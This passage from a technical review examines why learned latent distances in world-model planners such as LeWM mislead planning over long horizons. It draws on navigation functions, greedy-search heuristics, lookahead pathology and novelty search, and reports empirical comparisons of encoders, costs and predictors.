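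To write down β, the designer needs the position and radius of every obstacle. For other shapes, the designer also needs a change of coordinates that turns the real space into a round room with round obstacles. Rimon and Koditschek's *Exact Robot Navigation in Geometrically Complicated but Topologically Simple Spaces* uses such a change of coordinates to extend the construction to obstacles built from star-shaped pieces. It proves that a navigation function exists for any robot and any obstacle course, but constructing one requires complete information about the free space and the goal. LeWM does not have this information. Its predictor may have learned that a dot stops at a wall, but the squared latent distance has no term for walls.

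A navigation function also doesn't rank states by how far they are from the goal. Its value is 1 where the robot touches a pillar right beside the goal, and lower in open space on the far side of the room. This reversal is harmless to a robot that follows the slope in small steps, because a downhill path to the goal exists from almost everywhere, but a planner that compares end points 25 steps away might well choose the wrong one.

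### Heuristics for greedy search

In puzzle solving, a heuristic estimates the remaining cost of getting from a state to the goal. A*, the classic algorithm for finding lowest-cost solutions, explores states in order of the cost so far plus this estimate. Greedy best-first search ignores the cost so far and explores the state with the lowest estimate first. People use greedy search when A* would take too long, and usually assume that a more accurate heuristic will help both algorithms.

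Wilt and Ruml (2016), in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, found cases where a more accurate heuristic makes greedy search much slower. In one case, the Towers of Hanoi with 12 disks and four pegs, they compared two heuristics. One looks up the exact number of moves needed to place the 8 largest disks, ignoring the 4 smallest. The other adds the number needed for the 4 smallest disks. Neither overestimates the true cost, and the sum is never lower than the 8-disk figure, so the sum is always at least as accurate. With the sum, A* explored 2.2 million states on average instead of 4.6 million, but greedy search explored 36,023 instead of 771.

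Wilt and Ruml illustrate the reason with two states. In one, the large disks are one move from their places but the small disks are scattered, so the heuristic is 1 + 9 = 10. In the other, the small disks are already on the target peg but the large disks need 9 moves, so the heuristic is 9 + 0 = 9. Greedy search explores the second state and its descendants first, although it is much further from a solution. The small disks will have to leave the target peg to let the large ones in. The 8-disk heuristic scores the two states 1 and 9, which is the right order. There is also always a path to the goal along which this heuristic never rises, since moving the small disks out of the way does not change its value. When Wilt and Ruml gave the disks on top the highest move cost, the gap widened to 559,250 states against 730.

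The robot arm that dominates a pixel cost is like the small disks. It is quick to put in place but has to move away again before the cube can reach its target.

Like CEM, greedy search uses only the order that its scores produce. To measure order, Wilt and Ruml use Kendall's τ, a relative of Spearman's correlation that counts pairs:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (all pairs)

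They computed τ between the heuristic and the number of steps left to the goal. With no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the heuristic puts 70% of pairs in the right order. They then checked whether search got faster as they weighted the heuristic more heavily relative to the cost so far, with greedy search as the limit.

| Problem | Average error of the heuristic | τ with steps left | Is more weight on the heuristic always faster? |
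|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation with momentum | 15.7% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Grid path planning | 25.1% | 0.95 | Yes |
| Sorting 40 pancakes by flipping | 2.4% | 0.92 | Yes |
| Towers of Hanoi, 14 disks | 29.5% | 0.83 | Yes |
| Sliding tiles, equal costs | 33.4% | 0.55 | Yes |
| TopSpin, reversing 3 disks of a ring | 26.0% | 0.42 | Yes |
| Sliding tiles, unequal costs | 29.5% | 0.38 | No |
| TopSpin, reversing 4 disks | 32.9% | 0.27 | No |
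| City navigation, 4 links per place | 37.4% | 0.12 | No |
| City navigation, 3 links per place | 44.5% | −0.03 | No |

A τ of about 0.4 separates the successes from the failures among the ten problems, whereas the size of the error does not. The threshold falls in a narrow gap, between 0.38 and 0.42. A separate test of 17 heuristics for the Towers of Hanoi gives it some support, since greedy search also did very badly there below roughly 0.4. Most work on latent planners reports Spearman's correlation, which does not separate the same ten problems, since it is 0.46 for one of the successes and 0.52 for one of the failures.

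In city navigation, the heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal. A traveller can leave a city only through one central place, so a nearby location may still be many steps away. With 3 links per place, the heuristic has a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the remaining cost but almost none with the number of remaining steps, and greedy search explores more states than A*. When Wilt and Ruml raised the number of links to 5, greedy search did about as well as the best alternative, even though the correlation with steps stayed near zero. The correlation with cost had risen to 0.95. So greedy search can work well when the heuristic orders states well by either cost or steps. Their earlier paper, *Speedy Versus Greedy Search* (2015), found that heuristics for the number of remaining steps tend to have smaller local minima than heuristics for the remaining cost.

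Their remedy is to choose the heuristic by its τ. An algorithm searches backwards from the goal to get true step counts, then builds a heuristic piece by piece, each time keeping the addition that raises τ most. On a sliding-tile puzzle, greedy search with the resulting heuristic explored 427 states on average, compared with 17,641 for an average heuristic of the same size and 193,849 for the worst. The chosen heuristic was the fourth best of the 462 possible ones. The method needs the puzzle's exact rules, and for the tiles the backward search had to cover 1.5 million states.

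The threshold of 0.4 should not be applied to latent planners. Greedy search keeps a list of the states it has found but not yet explored, and returns to them when it reaches a dead end. In a finite puzzle it eventually finds the goal, so exploring states in a bad order only slows it down. LeWM's planner keeps no such list, so if a plan leads to a dead end, the next cycle starts there and minimises the same learned distance.

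### When looking further ahead hurts

A planner can also search deeper, looking more moves ahead before it applies its estimate. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proved that for an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. Most researchers had assumed that deeper search always helps, because chess programs improved steadily with depth.

Nau's games have two players, no draws and a regular structure in which, whenever a player's choice matters, m of the moves keep the win and n lose it. A program using minimax looks d moves ahead, estimates the positions there and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move for their own side. The errors in the estimates are independent. Nau shows that for almost every distribution of errors, and for all but finitely many m and n, the chance of choosing correctly tends to m/(m + n) as d grows, which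 is the chance that a random move is correct.

The simplest case has one good and one bad move at each such point. Suppose the estimate is just "won" or "lost", is right 90% of the time, and the program breaks ties at random. The program then chooses correctly 90% of the time when it looks one move ahead, 86% at two moves, 77% at four and 59% at eight. Accuracy falls because ties become more common. The two options get the same value 18% of the time at one move and 56% at eight. Each step of minimax combines several unreliable estimates into one, and after enough steps the result is only weakly related to who is winning.

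The theorem applies only when the search stops short of the end of the game, since a search that reaches the end makes no errors. Nau noted that chess and checkers do not appear to show the effect. Later work explained why. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) finds that when estimates are real numbers rather than a few fixed grades, a suitable model of their errors is enough to make the pathology disappear. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) finds that deeper search is most likely to hurt when there are many moves to choose from, when neighbouring positions differ greatly in value and when the estimate has few possible grades.

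Similar behaviour turned up in single-agent problems. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) studied it on maps from commercial computer games. The agents there look a few steps ahead, move, and correct their heuristic estimates as they go to avoid walking in circles. *Thinking too Much* (2008) traces much of the problem to these corrections, which help agents with a short lookahead more than those with a long one. In its experiment, the pathology was markedly smaller when errors were measured with the original, uncorrected heuristic.

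These conditions fit LeWM poorly. Its planner has no opponent and does not correct the cost as the agent moves, the cost takes a continuous range of values, and neighbouring states usually have similar latents. A longer horizon may still hurt because prediction errors build up, but that mechanism differs from Nau's. His result also concerns search depth, so it gives no reason to expect harm from sampling more candidates at a fixed horizon.

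### Mazes that punish closeness

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested what happens when a search has no information about closeness to the goal. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. They used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that gives higher-scoring networks more offspring and lets networks grow more complex over time.

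In one version of the experiment, a network's score was a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. Another version scored novelty, rewarding robots for ending up where few had ended before. Novelty was the average squared distance from a robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of past ones. A control version assigned scores at random. Each run tested at most 250,000 networks.

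| Maze | Solved with closeness | Solved with random scores | Solved with novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

Both mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the hard maze, the robot must move much further from the goal before it can reach it, and selecting robots for closeness to the goal filled the dead ends with robots. In the medium maze, selecting for closeness succeeded in every run, while random scores succeeded in about half. However, it took 56,334 tests on average, compared with 18,274 when selecting for novelty. The layout of the walls therefore determines whether straight-line distance helps the search, misleads it or makes no difference.

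The maze without outer walls shows the limits of novelty search, because a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, which taught it nothing about the maze. Novelty search works when the space of possible outcomes is small enough to fill. It also needs a way to recognise success. Lehman and Stanley stopped a run when a robot came within 5 units of the goal, so they used distance to test for arrival, not to guide the search. Testing for arrival requires much less of a distance than guiding a search does, and LeWM's latents might be good enough for it, since they order states correctly close to the goal.

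### Rewards for getting closer

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning when an agent has to learn to reach goals. The two methods below are model-free, meaning the agent learns by trial and error which actions to take, without predicting their outcomes. They apply the distance to states the agent has actually reached.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) starts with a toy problem in which a state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular row. The agent gets −1 at every step until it succeeds. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion states, so standard algorithms never reach the goal and learn nothing. The usual fix is to reward closeness, with −‖s − g‖² for a state s and a goal g. This works here because the squared distance between two rows is the number of bits that differ, so the proxy exactly equals the number of steps left. The paper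 warns that such a reward may be hard to apply to more complicated problems.

Hindsight Experience Replay keeps the same reward function but changes the goal. After a failed attempt, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time, with the state it ended in as the goal. This gives the agent successes to learn from without anyone having to specify a distance.

In *Keeping Your Distance* (2019), Trott and colleagues kept distance to the goal as the basis of the reward and tried to remove the traps it creates. They observe that rewarding closeness leaves the best state at the goal but can create local optima on the way. Their algorithm runs two attempts from the same start to the same goal, and each attempt earns an additional reward for ending far from where the other ended. Suppose one attempt ends in a trap t. If the other ends there too, its reward is −d(t, g). If it ends at some other state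 s, its reward is −d(s, g) + d(s, t), which by the triangle inequality is never less than −d(t, g). Leaving the trap therefore never lowers the reward and usually raises it, however far from the goal the agent has to go. Nobody has to locate the traps in advance, because they are found when attempts end in them. Trott and colleagues don't reward distance from a fixed location, since that could introduce a new local optimum.

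### Pixel distance and predicted images

Ebert and colleagues used an alternative to comparing whole images, in which the user marks one or more pixels on an object in the camera view and says where each should go. The model predicts where a marked pixel will be after each action, as a probability distribution over positions, and the cost of that step is the expected straight-line distance to its target. This cost ignores the arm unless the user marks it. It is smooth, and it rewards movement in the right direction even when the target is too far to reach within the horizon. It also accounts for uncertainty. If the model puts a pixel 5 units left or 5 units right of the target with equal probability, the expected cost is 5, even though the average position is on the target.

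However, the direction that lowers the cost is a straight line across the image. So if the robot has to push an object around a barrier, the cost has the same kind of false minimum that a wall creates in a potential field.

Video-prediction planners have a further source of failure because they apply their cost to a forecast. Khatib's robot reacted to its measured position, greedy search explores exact puzzle states, and Lehman and Stanley scored robots by where they actually ended up. In each case, states are ranked wrongly because the way to the goal first leads away from it, past a wall or through a state where finished work has to be undone. When the planner relies on a learned model, even a cost that ranks all real states perfectly can favour a plan whose predicted outcome never happens, and neither a navigation function nor a better heuristic would correct that. *Hierarchical Foresight*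 (2019) attributes the difficulty of long tasks to both the forecast and the cost, since predictions become less certain as the horizon grows and the pixel difference gives CEM little guidance.

Hu and colleagues separated errors in the cost from errors in the learned model by replacing the model with the simulator itself, so every prediction was exact and no failure could come from prediction error. A simulated robot had to push one of three objects 10 cm and leave it within 1 cm of its place in the goal image, which did not show the robot. With the ordinary pixel cost, planning succeeded in 16% of attempts, because CEM chose actions that moved the arm out of view instead of moving the object. With a cost that ignored the robot's pixels, it succeeded in 95%.

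## How well does a learned distance order states by how far they are from the goal?

The simplest test of a learned distance is to place the agent at known positions, encode an image of each, and compare the distances between the latents with the distances between the positions. This requires neither a planner nor a predictor. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) applies this test on TwoRoom, using a LeWM trained with an independent reimplementation.

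| Straight-line distance between positions | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 units | 15.92 | 0.668 | 648 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 | 1,288 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 | 1,208 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 | 1,329 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 | 960 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.029 | 733 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | negative | 691 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | negative | 283 |

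Pairs of positions less than 20 units apart already have a mean latent distance of 15.92, about 77% of the highest mean in the table. Beyond 80 units the mean hardly changes, so the latent distance orders a state 90 units from the goal and one 140 units away little better than chance. This flattening is a larger effect than the eventual fall in the mean, which Singh stresses because it means an agent can reduce the latent distance by moving away from the goal. The mean falls only from 20.68 to 19.93, or less than 4%.

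With the released LeWM weights, the learned distance has a rank correlation of 0.423 with straight-line distance, close to the 0.445 for Singh's model, so the reimplementation did not introduce the problem.

Straight-line distance is also a lenient standard, since a cost that ignored the wall could match it perfectly. LeWM's distance does slightly worse than such a cost. Singh compared pairs of states in the same room with equally separated pairs on opposite sides of the wall. At separations of 20 to 40 units, the squared latent distance was 13% lower across the wall, although the agent has further to walk. The difference shrank at larger separations, and at 80 to 100 units the squared distance was 2% higher across the wall.

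Singh doesn't claim to know why the distance flattens, but one likely reason is SIGReg, the regulariser in LeWM's loss, which pushes the latents towards a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each of 192 directions. Two independent draws from that distribution are about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. The measured distance flattens close to that level. An encoder that met SIGReg's target exactly would place nearly all randomly chosen pairs of states at almost the same distance, so the distance could barely show that some pairs are much further apart than others.

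The failures fit this pattern. In 50 attempts to reach goals 100 steps away, Singh's model failed 37 times. In 26 of those failures, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started, with a median final distance 1.41 times the original. The planner reached the goal in every attempt that started less than 60 units away, in 37% of those that started 60 to 100 units away, and in 6% of those that started 100 to 140 units away.

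### The cost around a single goal

Averages over many pairs don't show what a planner encounters on the way to one goal, so You et al. mapped the cost. They placed the TwoRoom agent at each of 1,882 permitted positions on a grid with 4-pixel spacing, encoded the image, and computed its squared latent distance to a given goal.

Every map had a basin around the goal, where the cost fell to zero. The cost rose sharply a short way from the goal, and the maps also had spurious basins farther away.

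For one start and goal, You and colleagues compared the cost with the length of the shortest path through the door. The rank correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal along that path, but −0.17 over the whole floor plan. The agent succeeds when it comes within 16 pixels of the goal, so all the positions in the 12-pixel range already count as success. The negative correlation is for a single goal, and over many goals the correlation is positive, at about 0.4 in Singh's figures.

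In a set of 100 tests with goals 25 steps away, the planner failed 8 times. Each time the agent entered one region and stayed there for the rest of the attempt. You and colleagues describe three of the stopping places:

- A low-cost band along a far corner of the starting room, 93 pixels from the goal by the shortest path. Only 5% of the map was cheaper.
- A spot against the far wall of the starting room, 109 pixels away. About 30% of the map was cheaper.
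- A pocket beside the doorway, 83 pixels away, where only 3% of the map was cheaper.

The second agent had not found an especially low cost. Even a shallow basin can trap an agent if the search finds no plan from there with a lower cost.

Despite such maps, LeWM reaches about 90% of TwoRoom goals at this offset. A plan also covers 25 steps, so when the goal is near, some candidates can end inside the goal's basin, where the cost is lower than anywhere else. The order of states outside the basin then matters less, but it does matter when the goal is too far away for any candidate to reach the basin. You et al. sorted their tests by the real distance between start and goal. On TwoRoom, the planner reached 99.8% of the goals in the nearest fifth but only 7.6% of those in the farthest. On Reacher, the two figures were 99.6% and 60%.

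The other three tasks have too many dimensions to map position by position, so the researchers sampled 10,000 recorded frames from each and compared the latent cost with a physical distance for every ordered pair of frames, roughly 100 million per task. On Reacher, the physical distance was the difference in joint angles. On Cube and PushT, it was the distance from the gripper or pusher to the object plus the distance from the object to the target. On all four tasks, the median cost rose over a short range as physical distance increased, then levelled off.

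### Other encoders and other formulas

*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) uses a more local test, which checks whether the latent distance to the goal is smaller for the closer of two neighbours of a state. A score of 1 means that it always is, and a score of ½ is chance. Several encoders ordered neighbours reliably one hop from the goal on a graph of neighbouring positions, with scores from 0.88 to 0.99 on TwoRoom and from 0.85 to 0.98 on a maze called PointMaze.

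Changing the distance formula seems to matter little. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared squared Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two latents, over 421 goal settings. Both distances remained useful over the same range for four of the five encoders, while squared Euclidean distance had the shorter range for the fifth.

The choice of encoder makes a bigger difference. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) compared LeWM with DINO-WM in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. For pairs of held-out frames, they computed the rank correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in task-relevant variables, such as an object's position and angle. The success rates below are averages over several search budgets with a variant of CEM.

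| Task | Rank correlation, LeWM | Rank correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWM | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 62.5% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 90.4% |

LeWM's 0.41 on TwoRoom is close to Singh's two values, even though three different groups trained the models. But TwoRoom is the only task where the model with the higher correlation also has the higher success rate. On PushT, DINO-WM has a much higher correlation than LeWM but plans worse. One likely reason is that DINO-WM predicts the outcomes of plans less accurately there. Its error is about eight times LeWM's when each is measured relative to the spread of the model's own latents. A correlation over random pairs of frames also includes many comparisons that a planner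 never makes, because one plan can reach only a small part of the state space.

### The position is still in the latent

On TwoRoom, the encoder keeps the position information that a distance needs, so lost information does not explain the distance's failures there. Singh fitted a linear formula to predict position from the latents, using 350 positions, and tested it on 150 others. It accounted for 99% of the variation in position (R² = 0.9922), with an average error of 1.7 units. Distances between the predicted positions correlated with the true distances at 0.99.

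A corkscrew shows how the position can be easy to read while the distance is misleading. Suppose that a state is a single number x, the goal is at x = 0, and the encoder turns x into three numbers:

z(x) = (x/10, cos x, sin x)

Multiplying the first number by 10 recovers x exactly, so a linear formula scores perfectly. The squared latent distance to the goal is

x²/100 + 4 sin²(x/2)

The learned distance is 0.93 at x = 1 and 4.10 at x = 3.14, but 0.39 at x = 6.28, one full turn from the goal. A planner would therefore choose x = 6.28 over x = 1. The first of the three numbers representing each state orders the states correctly, but it adds too little to the distance to outweigh the other two.

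Hu, Dubost and colleagues call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its *metric leverage*, and show that it equals twice the variance of the latents in that direction. A linear formula that reads the state from the latents can scale up a weak direction as much as needed, but the plain distance uses each direction at the strength the encoder gave it. They prove that the state can be perfectly readable even when the correlation between latent distances and state distances is arbitrarily close to zero.

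In this construction, the directions that don't hold the position are independent of the state. If 2 of 192 equally strong directions hold the position, squared latent distance and squared real distance have a correlation of only 0.10. TwoRoom must be different because its image depends only on the dot's position, so the other directions must also be functions of position, like the cosine and sine in the corkscrew.

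You and colleagues looked for such a shape by flattening the 1,882 TwoRoom latents into two-dimensional maps. Principal component analysis and metric multidimensional scaling, which are designed to preserve the overall spread and the straight-line distances respectively, folded the floor plan onto itself. Distances on these maps had rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.32 with real distances. Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP start from each latent's nearest neighbours instead. Isomap, for example, links each latent to its neighbours and measures distance by the shortest route through the links. All three methods unfolded the two rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.92.

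Their explanation is that the latents lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) inside the 192-dimensional space. Over short stretches the surface is almost flat, so straight-line distance works. Over longer stretches it bends, so an agent can move farther along it without getting farther away in a straight line. Where the surface bends back towards the goal's latent, it creates a spurious basin. This accounts for the flattening, the traps and the success of methods that follow neighbours. A planning cost measured along the surface also works better than straight-line distance, which supports the explanation.

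The evidence for the surface is strongest on TwoRoom, where You and colleagues could encode the whole floor plan and see it unfold. It is less direct for the other tasks, where the flattening could also come from weak metric leverage. But on all of them, distance along the surface rises with physical distance over the full range, and planning with it improves success on the more distant goals. The researchers conjecture that training produces such a surface because learning to predict keeps similar states close together while the regulariser stops the latents from collapsing. They also expect the approach to work less well where objects touch. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one that holds it, but only the second can lift it, so a surface that keeps similar images together may put these two states too close.

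### Better predictions, worse distances

If training shapes the distance only as a by-product, a model could become better at prediction while its distance becomes less useful. Singh compared four trained models on goals 100 steps away, allowing 150 steps to reach them. The prediction error is measured over one predictor step and scaled so that assuming nothing moves gives an error of 1.

| Model | Prediction error | Rank correlation with real distance | Change in mean latent distance, 80 to 300 units | Goals reached |
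|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.872 | +38.6% | 40 of 50 |
| Run 0 | not given | 0.846 | +34.9% | 33 of 50 |
| Corrected run | 0.116 | 0.445 | −3.3% | 13 of 50 |
| Released LeWM | 0.410 | 0.423 | −2.2% | 7 of 50 |

The models rank in the same order by number of goals reached as by rank correlation. Models with less accurate predictions tend to reach more goals, though the pattern is less consistent than Singh claims. The model with the largest error plans best, but the most accurate model comes third, not last. For nearby goals, 25 steps away, Singh's earlier paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), found instead that more accurate predictors had more success. On distant goals, the corrected run and the released model finished farther from the goal than an agent that acted at random.

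Four models, each with one training seed, provide limited evidence. With 50 tests per model, chance could explain the gap of seven goals between the top two and the gap of six between the bottom two. The gap between the two pairs is much larger, but Singh also trained the pairs differently. Runs 0 and 2 came from a faulty pipeline that passed on only one of every five actions. The movement implied by that action was wrong by about twice the distance the dot typically covered, which may explain the poor predictions. The pipeline also left out the standard scaling of images and actions.

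Another possible cause is the number of past frames given to the predictor, but Singh's two papers report it differently for Run 0. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports one frame for both runs with a usable distance and three for the other two models. The earlier paper lists three for Run 0. If the earlier paper is right, the number of frames cannot explain the split, and Run 0 differs from the corrected run only in the repairs to the pipeline. Either something in those repairs or chance in a single training run would then have spoiled the corrected run's distance. Run 2 is harder to interpret because it also had a lower learning rate, a different schedule and half the usual weight on SIGReg.

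The effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the latents use, was 18.6 for Run 0 and 67.8 for the corrected run. This fits the calculation about SIGReg, in which distances become more alike as the latents use more directions. If latents are normally distributed over k equally strong directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance between random pairs is about √(2/k) of its mean, which is 33% for 18.6 directions, 17% for 67.8 and 10% for all 192.

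The distant goals were also unusual. No episode in the dataset is longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead could only come from an episode that ran to the time limit. The agent that recorded the data reached its own target in only 91 of those 6,056 episodes. All four models were tested on this kind of goal, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but success rates might be different on more typical distant goals.

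### Ranking plans instead of states

A planner compares plans that all begin at the same state, using predicted outcomes. Wang and colleagues designed two tests for that situation. The first, *Plan-Real Spearman*, works as follows:

1. Draw 30 pairs of start and goal from recordings that the model did not train on.
2. For each pair, sample 64 action sequences from the distribution with which CEM begins its search.
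3. Use the world model to predict the outcome of each sequence, and compute its latent distance to the goal.
4. Run the same 64 sequences in the simulator, and measure how far each real outcome is from the goal state.
5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of 64 costs.
6. Average the correlations over the 30 pairs, leaving out any pair for which all the costs in a list are equal.

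The second test, *CEM-stage Spearman*, repeats the comparison during the planner's search. Wang and colleagues run the full search on 15 pairs, with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. They take 64 candidates from the first round to check whether the cost orders ordinary plans, 64 from the middle of the search, and the 30 elites from the last round to check whether the cost still distinguishes between good plans.

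On PushT, the real cost is a norm over seven coordinates that mixes positions in pixels with the block's angle in radians, so turning the block halfway round counts about as much as moving it 3 pixels. But the task requires the angle to be within 20 degrees of the goal, so a model can score well on these tests while ranking states badly by the block's rotation.

Wang and colleagues used the tests to study DA-LeWM (Decision-Aligned LeWM), which adds two small networks, called heads, to LeWM during training. The first, an inverse-dynamics head, takes two successive latents and estimates the actions between them. The second takes the current latent and a goal latent from 5 to 15 steps later, and estimates the demonstrator's next actions. The errors of both heads enter the loss with a weight of 0.1, and their gradients also change the encoder. After training, they discard the heads, so the planner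 is unchanged and still minimises plain latent distance.

Each version was trained on PushT for one pass through the data. The probe columns give R² for linear probes that predict the state, or the actions between two latents, from the model's representations.

| Version | State probe | Action probe | Plan-Real Spearman | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | +0.280 | 49.3% |
| LeWM with the inverse-dynamics head only | 0.89 | 0.88 | +0.420 | 64.0% |
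| DA-LeWM, both heads | 0.90 | 0.89 | +0.412 | 92.7% |
| LeWM without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.14 | +0.031 | 2.0% |

The first three versions differ by at most 0.03 on every probe, even though one of them succeeds nearly twice as often as another. Plan-Real Spearman does separate plain LeWM from the two versions with heads. For plain LeWM, the correlation was positive for only 24 of the 30 start-goal pairs. For the other six, the cost ranked the planner's opening candidates in no useful order or in a reversed one.

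However, rank agreement explains only part of DA-LeWM's success. A version with only one head has slightly higher agreement than the full model but succeeds 29 percentage points less often. The second head must help in some way that average rank agreement doesn't measure.

The values also depend heavily on which pairs are sampled. On random plans, Wang and colleagues measured plain LeWM at 0.280 over 30 pairs, 0.338 over 20 and 0.403 over 15. DA-LeWM scored higher in all three samples, at 0.412, 0.479 and 0.536, so the improvement is better supported than either model's exact value. A second DA-LeWM, trained from a different starting point, scored 0.436.

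Guessing actions might improve the distance because a model can only guess the action from two latents if the change between them carries information about the action. Across 38,400 recorded transitions, the rank correlation between the size of the action and the size of the change in the latent was −0.03 for plain LeWM, +0.38 with the inverse-dynamics head and +0.43 with both heads. With these heads, larger actions tended to move the latent further. Wang and colleagues note that training does not guarantee this, since a model could encode the action in the direction of the change without affecting its size.

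*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a much stronger effect from an inverse-dynamics head. It also ranked 64 random action sequences for each of 30 scenes, and adding the head to plain LeWM raised the ranking's correlation with the simulator from −0.02 to 0.84. Training the head on shuffled actions gave a correlation of 0.00, so an extra training task does not help by itself. On a harder version of the task, the head raised the correlation only to 0.12, but the sampled actions there typically moved the object by just 2.6 pixels, so there was little real difference between the plans to rank.

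The test fails on Cube for the same reason. Random actions often miss the cube, so in some samples 63 of the 64 plans had identical real costs. Wang and colleagues therefore do not report a rank correlation for that task. On Reacher, LeWM already scored 0.504 with a success rate of 82.0%, and DA-LeWM raised these only slightly, to 0.523 and 84.0%.

Longer training also narrows the gap on PushT. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, against the 96% that Maes and colleagues published for LeWM. Wang and colleagues report that DA-LeWM stayed ahead throughout training on all four tasks, but on PushT the heads mainly help the model learn a usable distance sooner. Comparisons with published figures can mislead. On TwoRoom, DA-LeWM's 96.0% is 9 points above the published figure for LeWM but below the 98.0% that plain LeWM scored after a single pass in Wang and colleagues' own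 test.

Removing SIGReg makes the latents collapse, which flattens the cost in a different way from the one Singh measured. With SIGReg, the highest cost among random plans was 3 to 30 times the lowest. Without it, the ratio was about 1.005. Rank agreement fell to almost zero on PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher, and success on Reacher dropped from 82.0% to 10.7%. SIGReg prevents this collapse, but an encoder can spread out its latents and still put distant states in the wrong order.

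### What an average correlation can miss

DA-LeWM's advantage in ranking shrinks as the search proceeds. These are the CEM-stage results on PushT:

| Version | First round | Middle of the search | Final elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | +0.403 | +0.227 | +0.036 |
| LeWM with the inverse-dynamics head only | +0.523 | +0.261 | −0.089 |
| DA-LeWM | +0.536 | +0.253 | −0.011 |

The versions with heads are clearly better in the first round. By the middle of the search, DA-LeWM's lead has fallen to 0.026, and among the elites no version ranks plans better than chance. The order lasts longer on Reacher, where LeWM still has a correlation of 0.220 among its elites.

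A correlation near zero among the elites may only mean that they are all good and nearly alike, but it may also mean that the search settled on plans with a low learned distance that don't get close to the goal. Telling these cases apart requires checking how close the elites actually get.

A correlation over *all* candidates can hide such a failure. Suppose that a planner scores 300 candidates and the cost puts the 30 worst first, while keeping every other pair in the right order. CEM then selects exactly the 30 worst plans. Each of those is 270 places from its true rank and each of the other 270 is 30 places off, so

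ρ = 1 − 6 (30 × 270² + 270 × 30²) / (300 × (300² − 1)) ≈ 0.46

This correlation is higher than any Plan-Real Spearman in the PushT comparison above, even though the planner made the worst possible choice. A rank correlation describes the whole set of candidates, but CEM acts only on the lowest-cost ones. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) makes the same point, so it also checks the ranking among the low-cost candidates.

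A better ranking can also bring little extra success. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares several costs on the same candidates, with the model and search budget held fixed. On PushT, a learned reachability cost improved the ranking of candidates more clearly than it improved the agent's success.

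## Is the distance wrong, or the prediction it is applied to?

A planner can choose a bad plan for three reasons. The distance may rank real outcomes in the wrong order. The predictor may misjudge where a plan leads, so that the planner applies a sound distance to the wrong outcome. Or the search may never sample a good plan that would have scored best. Each failure leaves the agent short of the goal, but each needs a different repair. To find the cause, researchers either replace one part of the planner with a perfect one or check how the planner would have scored a plan that works.

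### Exact predictions with the same distance

You et al. replaced LeWM's predictor with the simulator, an arrangement called an oracle predictor. For each candidate action sequence, they copied the environment's current state into a second simulator, ran the sequence there and encoded the last image with LeWM's encoder. (On PushT, setting the state does not restore the physics engine's internal values, so the second simulator replayed every action since the start of the episode.) The encoder, cost function and search stayed the same, so any remaining failures come from the distance or the search.

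They did this for the L2 cost and for a graph cost, which adds up short hops between neighbouring latents to measure distance along the curved surface they lie near. Each success rate below comes from 100 start-goal pairs, with one planner run per pair.

| Task | Goal offset | L2, learned predictor | L2, exact predictions | Graph cost, learned predictor | Graph cost, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
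| TwoRoom | 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 44% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| Cube | 50 | 44% | 52% | 53% | 71% |
| Cube | 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT | 25 | 90% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| PushT | 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT | 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On TwoRoom, success with the L2 cost fell by 5 to 8 points when the planner used exact predictions. The graph cost solved every pair with the same search and the same exact predictions, so the problem on this task is the L2 distance.

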